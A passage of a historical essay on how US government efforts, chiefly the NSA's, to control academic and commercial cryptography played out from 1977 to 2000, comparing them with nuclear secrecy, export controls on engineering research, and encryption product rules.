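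Leech and Chinworth give a much larger figure for the value of DES in its early years. They estimate that the programme produced a net benefit, valued as of 1973, of $215 million if industry would otherwise have agreed on its own standard three years later, or $603 million if agreement would have taken six years. These sums represent what retail banks saved between 1977 and 1982 by handling transactions electronically instead of on paper.

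However, the estimate is weak evidence of demand for encryption. Leech and Chinworth tried and failed to survey makers of encryption products, so they used published data on banks' operating costs. Their result depends on how much of the move to electronic transactions was due to DES. Banks could have saved a great deal by giving up paper even if they bought very little encryption equipment.

### Did export controls hold demand down?

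The government's own rules might have caused the low sales. The export figures include only what officials licensed, so they would have been low even if foreign customers had wanted much more. Some foreign demand certainly existed. From about 1970, a few American companies competed with Swiss and other European manufacturers to supply governments in Africa, South America and the Middle East, as well as some oil companies. A manufacturer that could not count on selling abroad also had less reason to develop a product for customers at home.

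This objection applies strongly to the export figures but less to the domestic evidence. American banks did not need an export licence to buy DES machines for use within the United States, yet the 1981 lecture described slow sales of commercial devices generally. The lecturer did not mention export controls as a reason.

Demand remained patchy even after officials loosened the export rules. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, wrote in the 2007 edition of their book that the system protecting internet purchases was very widely used, but that people encrypted only a small fraction of email, telephone calls and even web browsing. If export rules had been the main obstacle, encryption should have been much more widely used by then. The comparison is imperfect because products and customers had changed so much since 1981, but it suggests that many people did not want encryption enough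 to bother with it.

Export controls probably reduced sales, though nobody can now measure by how much. These lost sales do not support the idea that companies forced the NSA to retreat, because customers who never appeared could not have pressured anyone.

### What researchers expected and what Inman accepted

The disputes of 1977 and 1978 support the same conclusion. University lawyers, a chancellor and reporters played a part in the cases of the Cornell speakers and George Davida, but banks and equipment makers do not appear in the main accounts. Concern for American trade helped defeat the NSA's draft bill, but politicians could worry about trade even if no company had bought a cipher.

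Researchers could cite the prospect of a commercial market to argue for publishing their work before that market developed. Shortly before the Cornell symposium in October 1977, Hellman wrote a memo to Stanford's lawyer explaining why the work should be public. Corrigan-Gibbs quotes him as writing that "there is a commercial need today that did not exist in the 1940's". Hellman accepted that secrecy had served the Allies well in the Second World War. But he argued that growing computer use now threatened privacy and the economy, and that poor commercial cryptography was itself a danger to national security.

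The word "today" overstated demand, since people were buying very little. But the argument could succeed without current sales, as long as people believed that computers would soon carry information worth protecting and that someone should work out how to protect it.

At first Inman could not see why young academics were so interested in codes, because the NSA already supplied the government and he did not want to help drug dealers. He went to California to find out. Researchers there told him, he recalled, that "there's a whole new world emerging out there", and that it would need cryptography that the government was not going to provide. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA was not yet paying attention to the security of commercial computers.

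Inman recalled this more than thirty years later, but his January 1979 speech, long passages of which the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, supports his recollection. He said in the speech that he had no basis for estimating the size of the market for protecting civilian communications, but knew that many people forecast substantial growth at home and abroad. He also said that private work in cryptography could benefit the public, and that stopping it altogether would be "a disservice to everyone".

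Others in government were making similar arguments. In a paper for NTIA, the Commerce Department agency, a contractor warned that the growing vulnerability of civilian systems could itself threaten national security. The contractor also suggested that the government might need to support independent expertise in cryptography within the coming decade.

The expected market had a limited effect on policy. Inman still asked for new controls in the same speech, though accepting that the work had a legitimate purpose seems to have made him want narrower ones.

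### The banks refuse to give up DES

By the mid-1980s the NSA wanted to move DES users, who now had money at stake, to the secret algorithms it was putting inside sealed chips. It announced that it would not support DES when the standard came up for its five-yearly review in 1988, and wrote to tell the chairman of the banking industry's security standards committee. Stars and Stripes (1986) reported the plan on 1 November 1986 and warned that consumers would pay for the new equipment. The Treasury had issued its policy on authenticating transfers less than a month earlier.

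The bankers and their suppliers were furious. Diffie and Landau write that the industry had come under pressure to spend money on DES only a few years before. Banks also had a practical reason to refuse, because the foreign banks they dealt with could examine DES themselves but would have had to trust the Americans about a secret algorithm in a sealed chip.

Cheryl Helsing, a vice president of BankAmerica who chaired the American Bankers Association's data security committee, testified to Congress in 1987 that the NSA's new algorithms "absolutely cannot be used by the banking industry". The agency eventually agreed that financial companies could keep using DES-based technology, but Helsing said banks had spent sixteen months educating it about their business. In 1988 the National Bureau of Standards recertified DES over the NSA's objections.

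The banks had advantages that the researchers of 1977 lacked. They had already bought equipment, they had their own standards committee, and the Treasury relied on the same cipher. They could also tell Congress exactly what the NSA's plan would disrupt. Their victory may help explain why the agency could not easily regain control of civilian cryptography later in the decade. But they were defending their investment in a cipher the NSA had helped design, and they won six years after the agency had accepted voluntary review of academic papers.

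## Where cryptographers worked and who paid them

The researchers of 1977 had none of the advantages that helped the banks keep DES ten years later. Nearly all the well-known ones worked at American universities and relied on federal grants, so the government might have controlled them through American law or their funding.

One of the five usual explanations for why academic cryptography escaped NSA control is that enough people abroad could do the same work to make control pointless. Another possible reason, not among the five, is that civilian agencies the NSA did not run paid for much of the research. Conference and grant records fit the funding explanation better for the late 1970s. Foreign research grew quickly, but most of it appeared after Americans were publishing freely.

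### How the RSA report spread

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described their public-key system in a memorandum of April 1977 and sent it to Martin Gardner, the mathematics columnist of *Scientific American*. Gardner normally planned his columns several months ahead but quickly wrote one about the system for the August issue. *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years* (Gardner, 1977) explained the basic method. Readers could get the full memorandum free by sending Rivest a large self-addressed envelope, according to a passage of the column reprinted in *The Wonderful World of Bob and Alice* (2023).

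Diffie and Landau say that about 7,000 requests for the report came from around the world, but they give no breakdown by country, and some people who requested it may not have been able to use it. MIT stopped sending out copies after Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote a letter about ITAR, then resumed when the NSA denied any connection with the letter. Many readers waited more than four months. A legal order might have stopped distribution for much longer, since one employee's letter was enough to interrupt it.

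But the basic idea was already in a popular magazine, and the full paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, in February 1978. The government could no longer withdraw the paper, though it could still try to restrict later ones.

Shamir, one of the cipher's three inventors, was an Israeli working at MIT. On a literal reading of ITAR, Rivest and Adleman may have needed a licence to discuss the cipher with him, even while the three were inventing it.

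### Speakers at the first conferences

In 1977 cryptographers presented their work at meetings on broader subjects, such as the Cornell symposium on information theory. The people who had published the main results on public-key cryptography worked at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, so almost none of that work was done outside the United States.

The first CRYPTO conference met in Santa Barbara, California, from 24 to 26 August 1981. dblp's *1st CRYPTO 1981* lists it as an IEEE workshop on communications security. Gilles Brassard of the University of Montreal, who spoke there, later reproduced the programme with the speakers' institutions. The slides, Brassard (2019), in *Big Brother in a Quantum World*, give the following count:

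| Part of the programme | Talks | From outside the United States | Where those speakers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sessions | 33 | 8 (24%) | Britain 3, Canada 2, Israel 1, Sweden 1, Taiwan 1 |
| Informal "rump" session | 7 | 5 (71%) | Israel 2, Britain 1, Sweden 1, West Germany 1 |
| Total | 40 | 13 (33%) | Six countries |

These numbers are approximate, because the slides do not show every talk and Shamir spoke in both parts. A meeting in California probably also drew a larger share of Americans than the field as a whole had. Even so, foreigners gave about a third of the talks four years after the Cornell symposium. None of them worked in the Soviet bloc, but an American ban on publishing would not have stopped any of them from giving the same talk at home.

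NSA staff also took part. Larry Hatch described one of the agency's programmes in a session partly about funding, and Melville Klein joined a panel, moderated by Whitfield Diffie, on how to divide responsibility for national and commercial security. IACR's *Registrants at the first Crypto Conference* lists Shimon Even and Oded Goldreich of the Technion in Israel among those attending. So by August 1981, NSA staff were willing to discuss their work at an open meeting with foreign cryptographers present, although the agency had not yet accepted the voluntary review scheme.

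Cryptographers began to organise the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) a year later, at CRYPTO 82. David Chaum, who ran the conference, proposed it in his opening remarks. David Kahn wrote in his report on the meeting, reprinted in *Accounts of IACR Formation*, that there had been so many conferences in a short time that people thought someone should coordinate them. The association would also publish a bulletin. Six of the seven members of its first committee worked in the United States, and the seventh, Henry Beker, worked for Racal-Comsec, a British company.

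European cryptographers were already holding their own meetings. IACR's *List of Publications* has 35 papers from CRYPTO 82 and 25 from the first EUROCRYPT, also in 1982. The list does not give the authors' institutions, so it cannot show what share of them were foreign. Several of the EUROCRYPT papers were about voice scramblers, and others examined the security of DES, RSA and another kind of public-key system. The second European conference met in Udine, Italy, in March 1983. Its organisers came from two English colleges, a West German university and Beker's company.

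Public cryptography research grew from a few American groups to annual conferences on two continents in about five years. If Congress had banned publication in 1977, the law would have applied to nearly everyone doing important public work on public-key systems, but by 1983 the same law would not have reached a working research community abroad.

### Britain's secret discovery

James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found public-key methods before Diffie and Hellman did, but they worked for GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. They developed what they called "non-secret encryption" there in the early 1970s, and GCHQ did not announce it until 1997.

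*Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history centre, describes how the two agencies watched the secret become public. In June 1976 Diffie and Hellman presented the general concept at a computer conference but could not yet make it work. Ellis wrote in a classified paper that July that the pair had little idea how to do so. A month later they had found a method. It relied on a calculation that appeared hard to reverse, which Williamson had also used in a top-secret paper of 1974. On 15 October an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, recorded that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

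The British discovery is good evidence that separate groups could reach the same idea within a few years. It gave NSA officials a reason to doubt that silencing Diffie and Hellman would have kept the idea secret permanently. But it does little to show that foreign publication would have defeated American controls in 1977, because GCHQ published nothing. Governments could evidently keep such a discovery secret for more than twenty years if their own employees made it.

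Ellis was still keeping the secret in September 1982, when Diffie took him to a pub in Cheltenham and suddenly asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption. Ellis, who had already denied being a cryptographer, replied that Diffie had invented it.

### Shamir and the Israeli secrecy order

By 1981 Shamir had moved from MIT to the Weizmann Institute in Israel. At CRYPTO 82 he presented a fast way to break the basic version of a public-key system that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman had designed. Its security depended on the knapsack problem, which involves finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Each extra number doubles the possible combinations, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Shamir's method was a shortcut for the special lists that the cipher used.

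The US government did not rely on Merkle and Hellman's system, but Shamir's paper described the kind of attack that NSA officials feared academics would publish, and he worked outside American jurisdiction.

The US government did try to restrict a later invention by Shamir, using a secrecy order. In 1986 he, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige devised a way for people to prove their identity without revealing anything an impostor could reuse. It built on the "zero-knowledge" proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff had introduced in 1985. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (January 1988) explains the method and recounts the history of the order.

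A simplified version, for a customer using a card in a shop, works with a large public number n that is the product of two secret primes. The customer has a secret number s and publishes v, the remainder when s² is divided by n. All the later calculations also keep only the remainder after division by n:

1. The customer picks a random number r and sends the shop r².
2. The shop replies with 0 or 1, chosen at random.
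3. If the shop sent 0, the customer sends r. If it sent 1, the customer sends r × s.
4. The shop squares the answer. It should get r² in the first case and r² × v in the second.

An impostor who correctly guesses the shop's choice can prepare a false answer. But nobody can prepare for both choices without knowing s, since anyone who had both r and r × s could work out s. The impostor therefore fails each round half the time, and the chance of passing 20 rounds in a row is about one in a million. The shop sees only random-looking numbers and cannot use them later to pose as the customer. Finding s from v is as hard as factoring n.

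The three Israelis applied for a US patent on 9 July 1986. The application mentioned possible military uses, so the Patent Office had to send it to the defence agencies. On 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline, the office imposed a secrecy order at the request of the US Army. Under the order, the inventors faced two years in prison or a $10,000 fine for unauthorised disclosure. The order also required them to warn every American who had already learned of the work and to report the names of the foreigners who had.

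By then many people already knew about the work. The inventors had spoken about it in Israel, Europe and the United States during the summer of 1986, including at the International Congress of Mathematicians and at CRYPTO 86. The Weizmann Institute was also mailing a paper on the related Fiat–Shamir scheme to anyone who asked. In *Closing the Barn Door, American Style*, Outerbridge (1987), writing from Toronto, posted a newspaper report about the order to an online discussion group and encouraged readers to request the paper as a collector's item. In the report, Shamir said that he had been born, raised and educated in Israel and was surprised to get such a letter.

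Shamir had also submitted a paper to a computing conference in New York that May, and he warned its programme committee that it might have to destroy its copies. The committee told colleagues, scientists at Bell Labs made phone calls, and someone alerted a *New York Times* reporter. Several of these people contacted the NSA. Within two days the government rescinded the order, though it did not officially tell Shamir for another month and a half.

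According to Landau, the NSA had not known of the order before the Patent Office imposed it, and would not comment on whether it had helped get the order lifted. Shamir told an audience of about 300 at his talk on 26 May that "the NSA guys" had been extremely helpful behind the scenes, and the agency's own historian later agreed that it had helped. Landau thought the order would probably have been lifted anyway, because the Army had made a mistake.

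She suggests that the NSA wanted to stay on good terms with researchers because it learned about their work from the papers they sent in. By early 1988 they had submitted more than 500 papers for voluntary review. The NSA had asked for changes in only a small number, but at least one researcher had withheld work at its request. These figures suggest that more people took part later in the decade than the early counts implied. An unnecessary fight with a leading cryptographer could have put that cooperation at risk.

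American officials lifted the order in 1987, and the official reason they gave was that the inventors were not US citizens. But that was after the mid-1980s, and they had been able to impose the order only because the inventors had applied for an American patent. The scheme later got its patent, and according to the Weizmann Institute's *Protecting Computer Systems and Communication Networks*, companies used it in smart cards for satellite television.

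### Whether foreign research came in time

American officials in the late 1970s usually treated foreigners as a reason for more control. In his January 1979 speech, reprinted by the House Committee on Government Operations, Admiral Inman listed international seminars by American experts among his concerns. He said that when the NSA asked for secrecy orders, it considered only the harm of advanced cryptographic technology spreading abroad. He evidently thought that foreigners still had much to learn from Americans, which was reasonable at the time.

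Some of Inman's staff were more pessimistic. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, wrote in the agency's technical journal in early 1979 that the surest hardship ahead was "the growing awareness and education of the world at large". He expected the agency's technical lead to shrink as others discovered and shared ideas that it had thought only it knew. His prediction that control would fail is some support for the foreign explanation. But Inman asked for new powers at about the same time, so the NSA's leadership had not yet given up on control.

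The spread of research abroad therefore explains the government's failure to regain control better than it explains the initial loss. By April 1982, when the NSA accepted voluntary review, an American law could no longer have kept the subject secret. A law passed in 1977 might have delayed progress by several years, and officials worried about ciphers then in use would have valued the delay.

### Who paid for the early research

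Cryptographers had civilian funding before the dispute began. The memorandum on RSA acknowledged grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Office of Naval Research. The NSF had also supported Hellman at Stanford and the work behind George Davida's cipher device.

This reflected a large change in how the government paid for science. According to figures from the House Committee on Government Operations, the Defense Department provided $72 million of the $162 million in federal spending on basic research in 1952, or 44 percent, while the newly founded NSF provided $1 million. By 1980 the Defense Department's share had fallen to about 10 percent, and the NSF was spending $814 million, almost twice as much as Defense. Cryptography was a tiny part of these totals, but a mathematician who wanted federal money to study ciphers in 1952 would have had few sources besides the military,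 whereas by the 1970s the NSF was a large civilian agency whose job was to support research for its own sake.

The NSA did see some of the proposals in advance. It reviewed and approved the application for the NSF grant that funded Rivest's part of RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the application's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". This implies that the NSA would have tried to block the grant if its reviewers had understood what the research would produce. Basic research is hard to control through grants because applicants often do not know what they will find.

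### The NSF's rules and the visit of April 1977

David Boak and Cecil Corry of the NSA visited the NSF on 20 April 1977, just as the MIT group was finishing its memorandum. According to Diffie and Landau, Fred Weingarten of the NSF remembered "two very grim men". His lawyers had already told him that the foundation could fund cryptography. He agreed to send Boak and Corry cryptography proposals for review, but he refused to accept secret reviews, by which he meant being told not to support a project without being told why.

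Weingarten also explained that the NSF would reject proposals only for documented scientific reasons. In his notes he wrote that the NSA was worried about its secrets but also seemed to want to keep control of the field. He thought giving such an agency responsibility for banking, mail and other civilian systems should require a serious debate "at higher levels of government than represented by peanuts like me". Until then, he wanted no informal agreements about which projects to fund.

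In November his superior, John Pasta, put the arrangement in writing. The NSF would send the NSA copies of relevant proposals and welcome technical comments. Any comment would go into the project's file, and applicants could ask for a full copy of it with the reviewer's name removed. These rules made it difficult for the NSA to stop a project quietly. If a reviewer wrote that a proposal was dangerous, the applicant could read the objection and answer it, or show it to a reporter. If the reviewer gave no reason, the NSF would ignore the advice.

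The refusal was firm at Weingarten's level, but the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, was less firm. In September 1978 he suggested to Inman that the NSA start its own programme of unclassified university research, worth $2 million to $3 million a year. He added that the NSF could often reduce its spending in an area that another agency supported. Inman replied two weeks later that the proposal was "most attractive" and would let the NSA manage the basic research. Atkinson wrote again in December to ask how the plans were going.

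If they had carried this out in full, the NSA could have become the main funder of American academic cryptography without any new law. Atkinson seems to have seen this as ordinary good management, since he thought every agency should support research relevant to its own work. He also hoped it would prevent future disputes.

### Adleman's grant and what followed

When the NSA was ready to begin funding research in 1980, Inman chose proposals by Leonard Adleman and Rivest to start with. The NSF told Adleman that it would not fund the parts the NSA wanted. *Science* reported that this was apparently the first time the foundation had refused money for reasons unrelated to merit.

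Adleman called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies". He was studying what makes some calculations hard and others easy, a central question in computer science, and Rivest feared that officials were stretching the definition of cryptography until it covered basic research throughout the field.

Adleman could refuse the NSA's offer because he had applied to the NSF and could press it to pay. Diffie and Landau report that the two agencies eventually agreed that both would fund cryptography, and that the NSF would tell applicants about the NSA's grants but would not make anyone accept them. The NSF could still attach its own security conditions, as it did with Adleman, but the agreement kept the NSA from becoming the only source of support.

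Military funding was a more promising route for the NSA. After discovering that the Navy had helped pay for RSA, Inman visited the head of the Office of Naval Research and got a commitment that the office would coordinate future cryptography grants with the NSA. Corrigan-Gibbs points out that agencies often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal, so outsiders can't tell how many projects this arrangement stopped. But researchers who lost naval money could still apply to the NSF, so the commitment was much less useful to the NSA than it would have been in the 1950s.

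Independent funding explains how the field grew outside the NSA's control and why the agency could not quietly shut it down afterwards. The timing supports this explanation better than it supports foreign research, because the grants came first. NSA officials also approached both the NSF and the Navy about funding, which suggests they thought it mattered.

Funding does not explain why researchers were free to publish. The US government can forbid an inventor to disclose work it did not pay for, as it did for nearly six months with Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler. Much of the research was theoretical and probably cheap, so a determined professor might have continued without a grant. Losing federal money would have mainly made it harder to support graduate students, who did some of the important early work.

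When the NSA began making its own unclassified grants, Hellman was one of the first to apply. Landau reported in 1988 that some computer scientists were disturbed by the growing share of military money in their field, but that the loss of civilian funding they had feared had not happened.

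## How cryptography compares with fields where controls held

The controls on nuclear research were the model for the powers the NSA wanted. But for decades hardly anyone could do serious work on nuclear weapons except through the government, while university cryptographers could get grants from a civilian agency. Defence-related engineering and encryption products also stayed under tighter control than cryptography papers did.

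### Nuclear information and the Atomic Energy Act

Physicists began to censor themselves before any law required it. In April 1940, American scientists agreed not to publish papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov searched American and British journals early in 1942 and noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing. He deduced that the United States had made the work secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

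After World War II, Congress first considered a bill that would have let basic nuclear science circulate freely. Senators rewrote it after news of Soviet spying on atomic projects broke in early 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. This data was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

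Critics called such information "born classified" because it was secret from the moment someone thought of it. Under the ordinary system, information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. The National Academies noted in 1982 that the government also needed some existing connection with the information, such as owning it or having paid for it. The government therefore could not have classified a professor's privately funded cipher under that system.

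The Act did not specify whether Restricted Data included the ideas of people who had never seen a government secret. In 1947 the Attorney General thought Congress had meant to include them. He suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt, but Congress never added them.

The question became urgent in 1960, when several companies began to explore the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. The Commission's staff worked for years on a rule for private Restricted Data. In 1965 the Office of Legal Counsel told them it was not fully satisfied that the Act applied to such data. The Commission never issued the rule and relied instead on contracts that bound the companies to its secrecy terms without paying them. Even with a strong statute, it preferred to get companies' agreement rather than test its power over private ideas.

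Control over reactor data loosened much sooner than control over weapons data. Companies wanted to build power stations, and a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let them see some Restricted Data if they followed the Commission's security rules. In 1953, the Commission's director of classification had told Congress that it was pointless to withhold reactor data once other countries had published it. A patent lawyer testified to Congress that by 1957 officials who had once released data "by the spoonful" were releasing it "by the shovelful". Commercial demand and foreign knowledge can evidently weaken secrecy even under a strict law, though it probably helped that reactor data was less dangerous than a bomb design.

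### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The government did not claim he had seen classified documents. It learned of the article when the Department of Energy, which had taken over the Commission's weapons work, received a copy to check for accuracy. The department's reviewers decided parts of the article were Restricted Data and asked for changes. The magazine refused, and on 9 March the Justice Department obtained a temporary court order blocking publication.

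Judge Robert Warren replaced it with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. His reasoning had three main steps:

- The statute applied. It was a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that this would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the Attorney General could ask a court to prevent it. The magazine argued that the Act never mentioned publishing, but Warren held that the words "communicates, transmits or discloses" included it.
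- The harm was serious enough. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it took a large industry and skilled scientists. But the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He compared this to publishing troop movements in wartime, and wrote that a mistake in this case could cost lives.
- The information was not already public. Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find elsewhere. He also thought that Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant facts and put them together.

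This reasoning could have helped the NSA, because Warren was worried about harm that might come years later through a foreign government's decisions, much like the damage NSA officials expected from cryptography papers. Justice Department lawyers thought such remote harm could not justify requiring a license for a lecture under ITAR. But Warren's case involved a statute that specifically covered the subject and a weapon that could destroy a city.

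The injunction failed because a newspaper published much the same information. It came from a letter that Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent to three members of Congress and several newspapers on 27 August. Officials tried to warn every recipient, and on 15 September they obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that seemed about to print the letter. The *Madison Press Connection*, which was not on the officials' list of recipients, published it the next day. The government dropped both cases on 17 September, just over six months after it first went to court.

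No higher court ruled on the injunction. Diffie and Landau believe the government dropped the case because it was virtually certain to lose on appeal, but this is a guess, since the appeals court had heard the arguments and not yet decided. The Department of Energy told Congress that the Act had been an effective legal tool. At a hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey suggested that the threat of using the law had become a better weapon than the law itself, and a department lawyer replied that this "may very well be true". The threat was expensive to resist, as the magazine had spent about $250,000 on its defence.

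Going to court also confirmed that Morland was right, because Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, stated in a public affidavit that the article correctly described, in general, the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon. The NSA's G Group had warned Inman of a similar risk in 1977, when it said foreign governments could learn more from a public dispute than from the papers.

### Why the NSA could not borrow the nuclear model

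The NSA had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence did list parts of the Act among the rules thought to affect cryptology, in a footnote to its 1978 summary, but the House committee could not see why. The NSA's own draft act never had a serious chance of passing, and Congress was unlikely, for several reasons, to pass the kind of law for cryptography that it had passed for nuclear weapons.

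The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 preserved secrecy that already existed. The government held the documents, owned the plants and employed most of the experts, so the Act mainly required people who already worked under security rules to keep following them. A similar law for cryptography in 1978 would have had to make secret a subject that professors were already publishing on and teaching. Atomic energy also played no part in most Americans' daily lives in 1946, whereas people expected ciphers to protect bank payments and computer files by 1978.

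Someone with a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium and the industry to process it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on this, and its inspectors monitored materials instead of trying to suppress information. The House committee thought the treaty amounted to an admission that the basic know-how was already public. Cryptography once had a similar bottleneck. According to the NSA's internal history, only governments had the resources for serious work. Computers changed that. Hellman argued in a March 1980 draft that modern electronics made secure systems relatively easy to build, and that other countries had the expertise. He was a party to the dispute, but the presence of foreign speakers at the first CRYPTO conference in 1981 supports his claim about foreign expertise.

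### University science and the export rules, 1980 to 1985

Researchers in other fields also came into conflict with the government. In February 1980 the Commerce Department told the American Vacuum Society that it needed an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries to a California conference on magnetic bubble memory. This technology stored computer data in tiny magnetised regions. Physics Today later reported that the society had to "disinvite" several people from the Soviet bloc. After the State Department intervened, Commerce relented but imposed conditions on what speakers could disclose.

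The exemption for published information led to odd distinctions. Another of the society's meetings went ahead as planned because its proceedings, unusually, would be published. The society asked the government to exempt talks at any technical meeting open to the public, even if they were never published.

Similar restrictions soon reached other fields. According to Physics Today, the State Department sent physics departments questionnaires about the professional trips of their graduate students from China. In a letter reprinted by the National Academies, university presidents complained to three cabinet secretaries that the Commerce Department had told at least one university to keep certain foreign scholars out of its sponsored research.

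The largest confrontation took place at the optical engineering symposium in San Diego in August 1982. Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* reported that authors withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. The night before the symposium opened, the Commerce Department sent the organisers a telegram warning that some talks might break the export rules. In the morning, Defense Department officials called authors to a hotel room one at a time and asked whether the department had sponsored their work and whether they had clearance. One industrial engineer said that nobody had asked him to withdraw, but that he did so because he was scared of the penalties.

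The officials' first question helps to explain why optical engineers gave way when cryptographers had not. Many of the engineers seem to have depended on defence contracts, directly or through their employers, and an engineer at a defence contractor had more to lose than Hellman did. At a meeting in New Orleans in February 1983, an Army scientist withdrew a paper on fibre optics for missiles, the other speakers followed, and the organisers cancelled the session. But Hughes Aircraft continued to display its fibre-optic guidance system in the exhibition hall nearby.

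The National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering had meanwhile set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel reported in October 1982 that neither ITAR nor EAR was an effective or appropriate way to restrict university research, and that most of this research should be exempt. It wanted the government to drastically shorten its list of militarily critical technologies and limit the use of contract terms to control publication. It accepted restrictions only in a narrow "gray area" of research that met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, have military or sensitive industrial uses, and offer the Soviet Union a significant benefit soon. The United States also had to be the only source, unless other friendly countries that had the information protected it equally well. Academic cryptography would probably have failed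 this last condition by 1982, since people in Israel and several European countries were publishing their own results.

Officials had trouble agreeing on a response. Physics Today counted 44 government efforts to study or carry out export controls, spread across about ten departments and agencies. In early 1983 an interagency group met for up to eight hours at a time and wrote seven drafts of a policy, but disbanded without agreeing on any of them.

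President Reagan settled the main question in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and it said those results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required an agency to control federally funded fundamental research, the agency had to classify it. The directive exempted restrictions set by statute, so the export laws still applied.

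Cryptography won its freedom separately from other fields, and earlier. The NSA accepted voluntary review in April 1982, six months before the Corson panel reported and more than three years before NSDD-189. Pressure on other fields grew just as pressure on cryptographers was easing. Foreign cryptographers were discussing their work with NSA staff in Santa Barbara in August 1981, whereas some courses and conferences on composite materials were closed to foreigners as late as 1984, according to a list in a later National Academies report.

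Wallerstein gives some reasons why the same arrangement would have been difficult in other fields. Only a few dozen people worked in public cryptography, most of them knew each other, and few of their papers worried the NSA. The NSA also used cryptography itself and had the expertise to judge the papers. No single agency could do this for optics or materials science.

The wider settlement probably made cryptographers' gains harder to reverse, but it gave them little that was new. It may even have left them slightly more exposed than other scientists, because Reagan's 1982 order on classified information named cryptology as a subject that officials could classify, and NSDD-189 still let them classify government-funded work in the field.

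### Cryptographic ideas and cryptographic products

Encryption products are the closest comparison to cryptography papers, because the same agency was trying to control the same technology. But the export rules for products lasted until the late 1990s. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), most products with keys longer than 40 bits still came under the State Department's munitions rules at the time, unless the department gave up jurisdiction.

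By then it was becoming hard to separate ideas from products. The programmer Philip Zimmermann had written Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with much longer keys than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book but still claimed control over source code in electronic form.

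The rules had also lost much of their effect on foreign buyers. The NSA's historian cited a March 1994 count of 1,952 products in 33 countries. Some were probably American or weak, and the count did not measure sales. But foreign customers who could not buy from an American company in the 1970s had mostly turned to a few European manufacturers, and by 1994 they had far more options.

The government loosened the rules in stages:

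- In 1996 it moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It also offered to let companies export DES products fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop systems with key recovery, which would give the authorities a way to obtain users' keys.
- In September 1998 it allowed freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits. Customers by then wanted 128 bits.
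- In January 2000 it largely stopped using key length as a test. Companies could export mass-market products after a single review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days.
- In July 2000, after the European Union had removed its own internal controls, it dropped the licence requirement for exports to EU members and several other allies.

Diffie and Landau give most of the credit to the internet, which created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore and made information harder to stop at a border. They also point to open-source software, which anyone can copy and change. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would not be secure enough unless companies could also sell the secure version abroad.

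Politics affected the timing. By the time Vice President Al Gore acted in 1999, a bill to relax the controls had passed five House committees. Gore, who wanted Silicon Valley's support for a presidential campaign, announced that the administration would change the rules itself. The government also feared that the *Bernstein* litigation would reach the Supreme Court. Diffie and Landau, who describe these events, worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules, but the order of events does not depend on their opinion of the policy.

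The NSA again kept some of the controls it valued most. The 2000 rules remained stricter for sales to foreign governments and for products that protect large communications networks, which Diffie and Landau describe as the main target of American communications intelligence.

### The cases side by side

The entries for each condition are judgements, and several could reasonably be different. "Physical chokepoint" means a material, machine or identifiable seller that the government could control.

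| Case | Statute covering it | Civilian market | Foreign capability | Publicity | Physical chokepoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons design, 1946–1979 | Yes, though unclear for private ideas | None | A few governments | Heavy in 1979 | Strong: fissionable material and plants | Mostly held; failed against one article |
| Reactor data, 1950s | Yes | Growing | Growing | Mostly expert criticism | Strong | Loosened |
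| Defence-related engineering papers, 1980–1985 | Export laws, doubtful for open research | Often large | Varied | Critical, mainly among scientists | Partial: contracts and access to meetings | Mixed |
| Cryptography papers, 1977–1982 | None that clearly applied | Small, but expected to grow | Small, then growing | Mostly hostile | None | Controls failed |
| Encryption products, 1977–1995 | Yes | Small, then growing | Some, then widespread | Limited, then hostile | Fairly strong: known manufacturers | Held |
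| Encryption products, 1996–2000 | Yes | Large | Widespread | Hostile | Weak: software copied online | Loosened |

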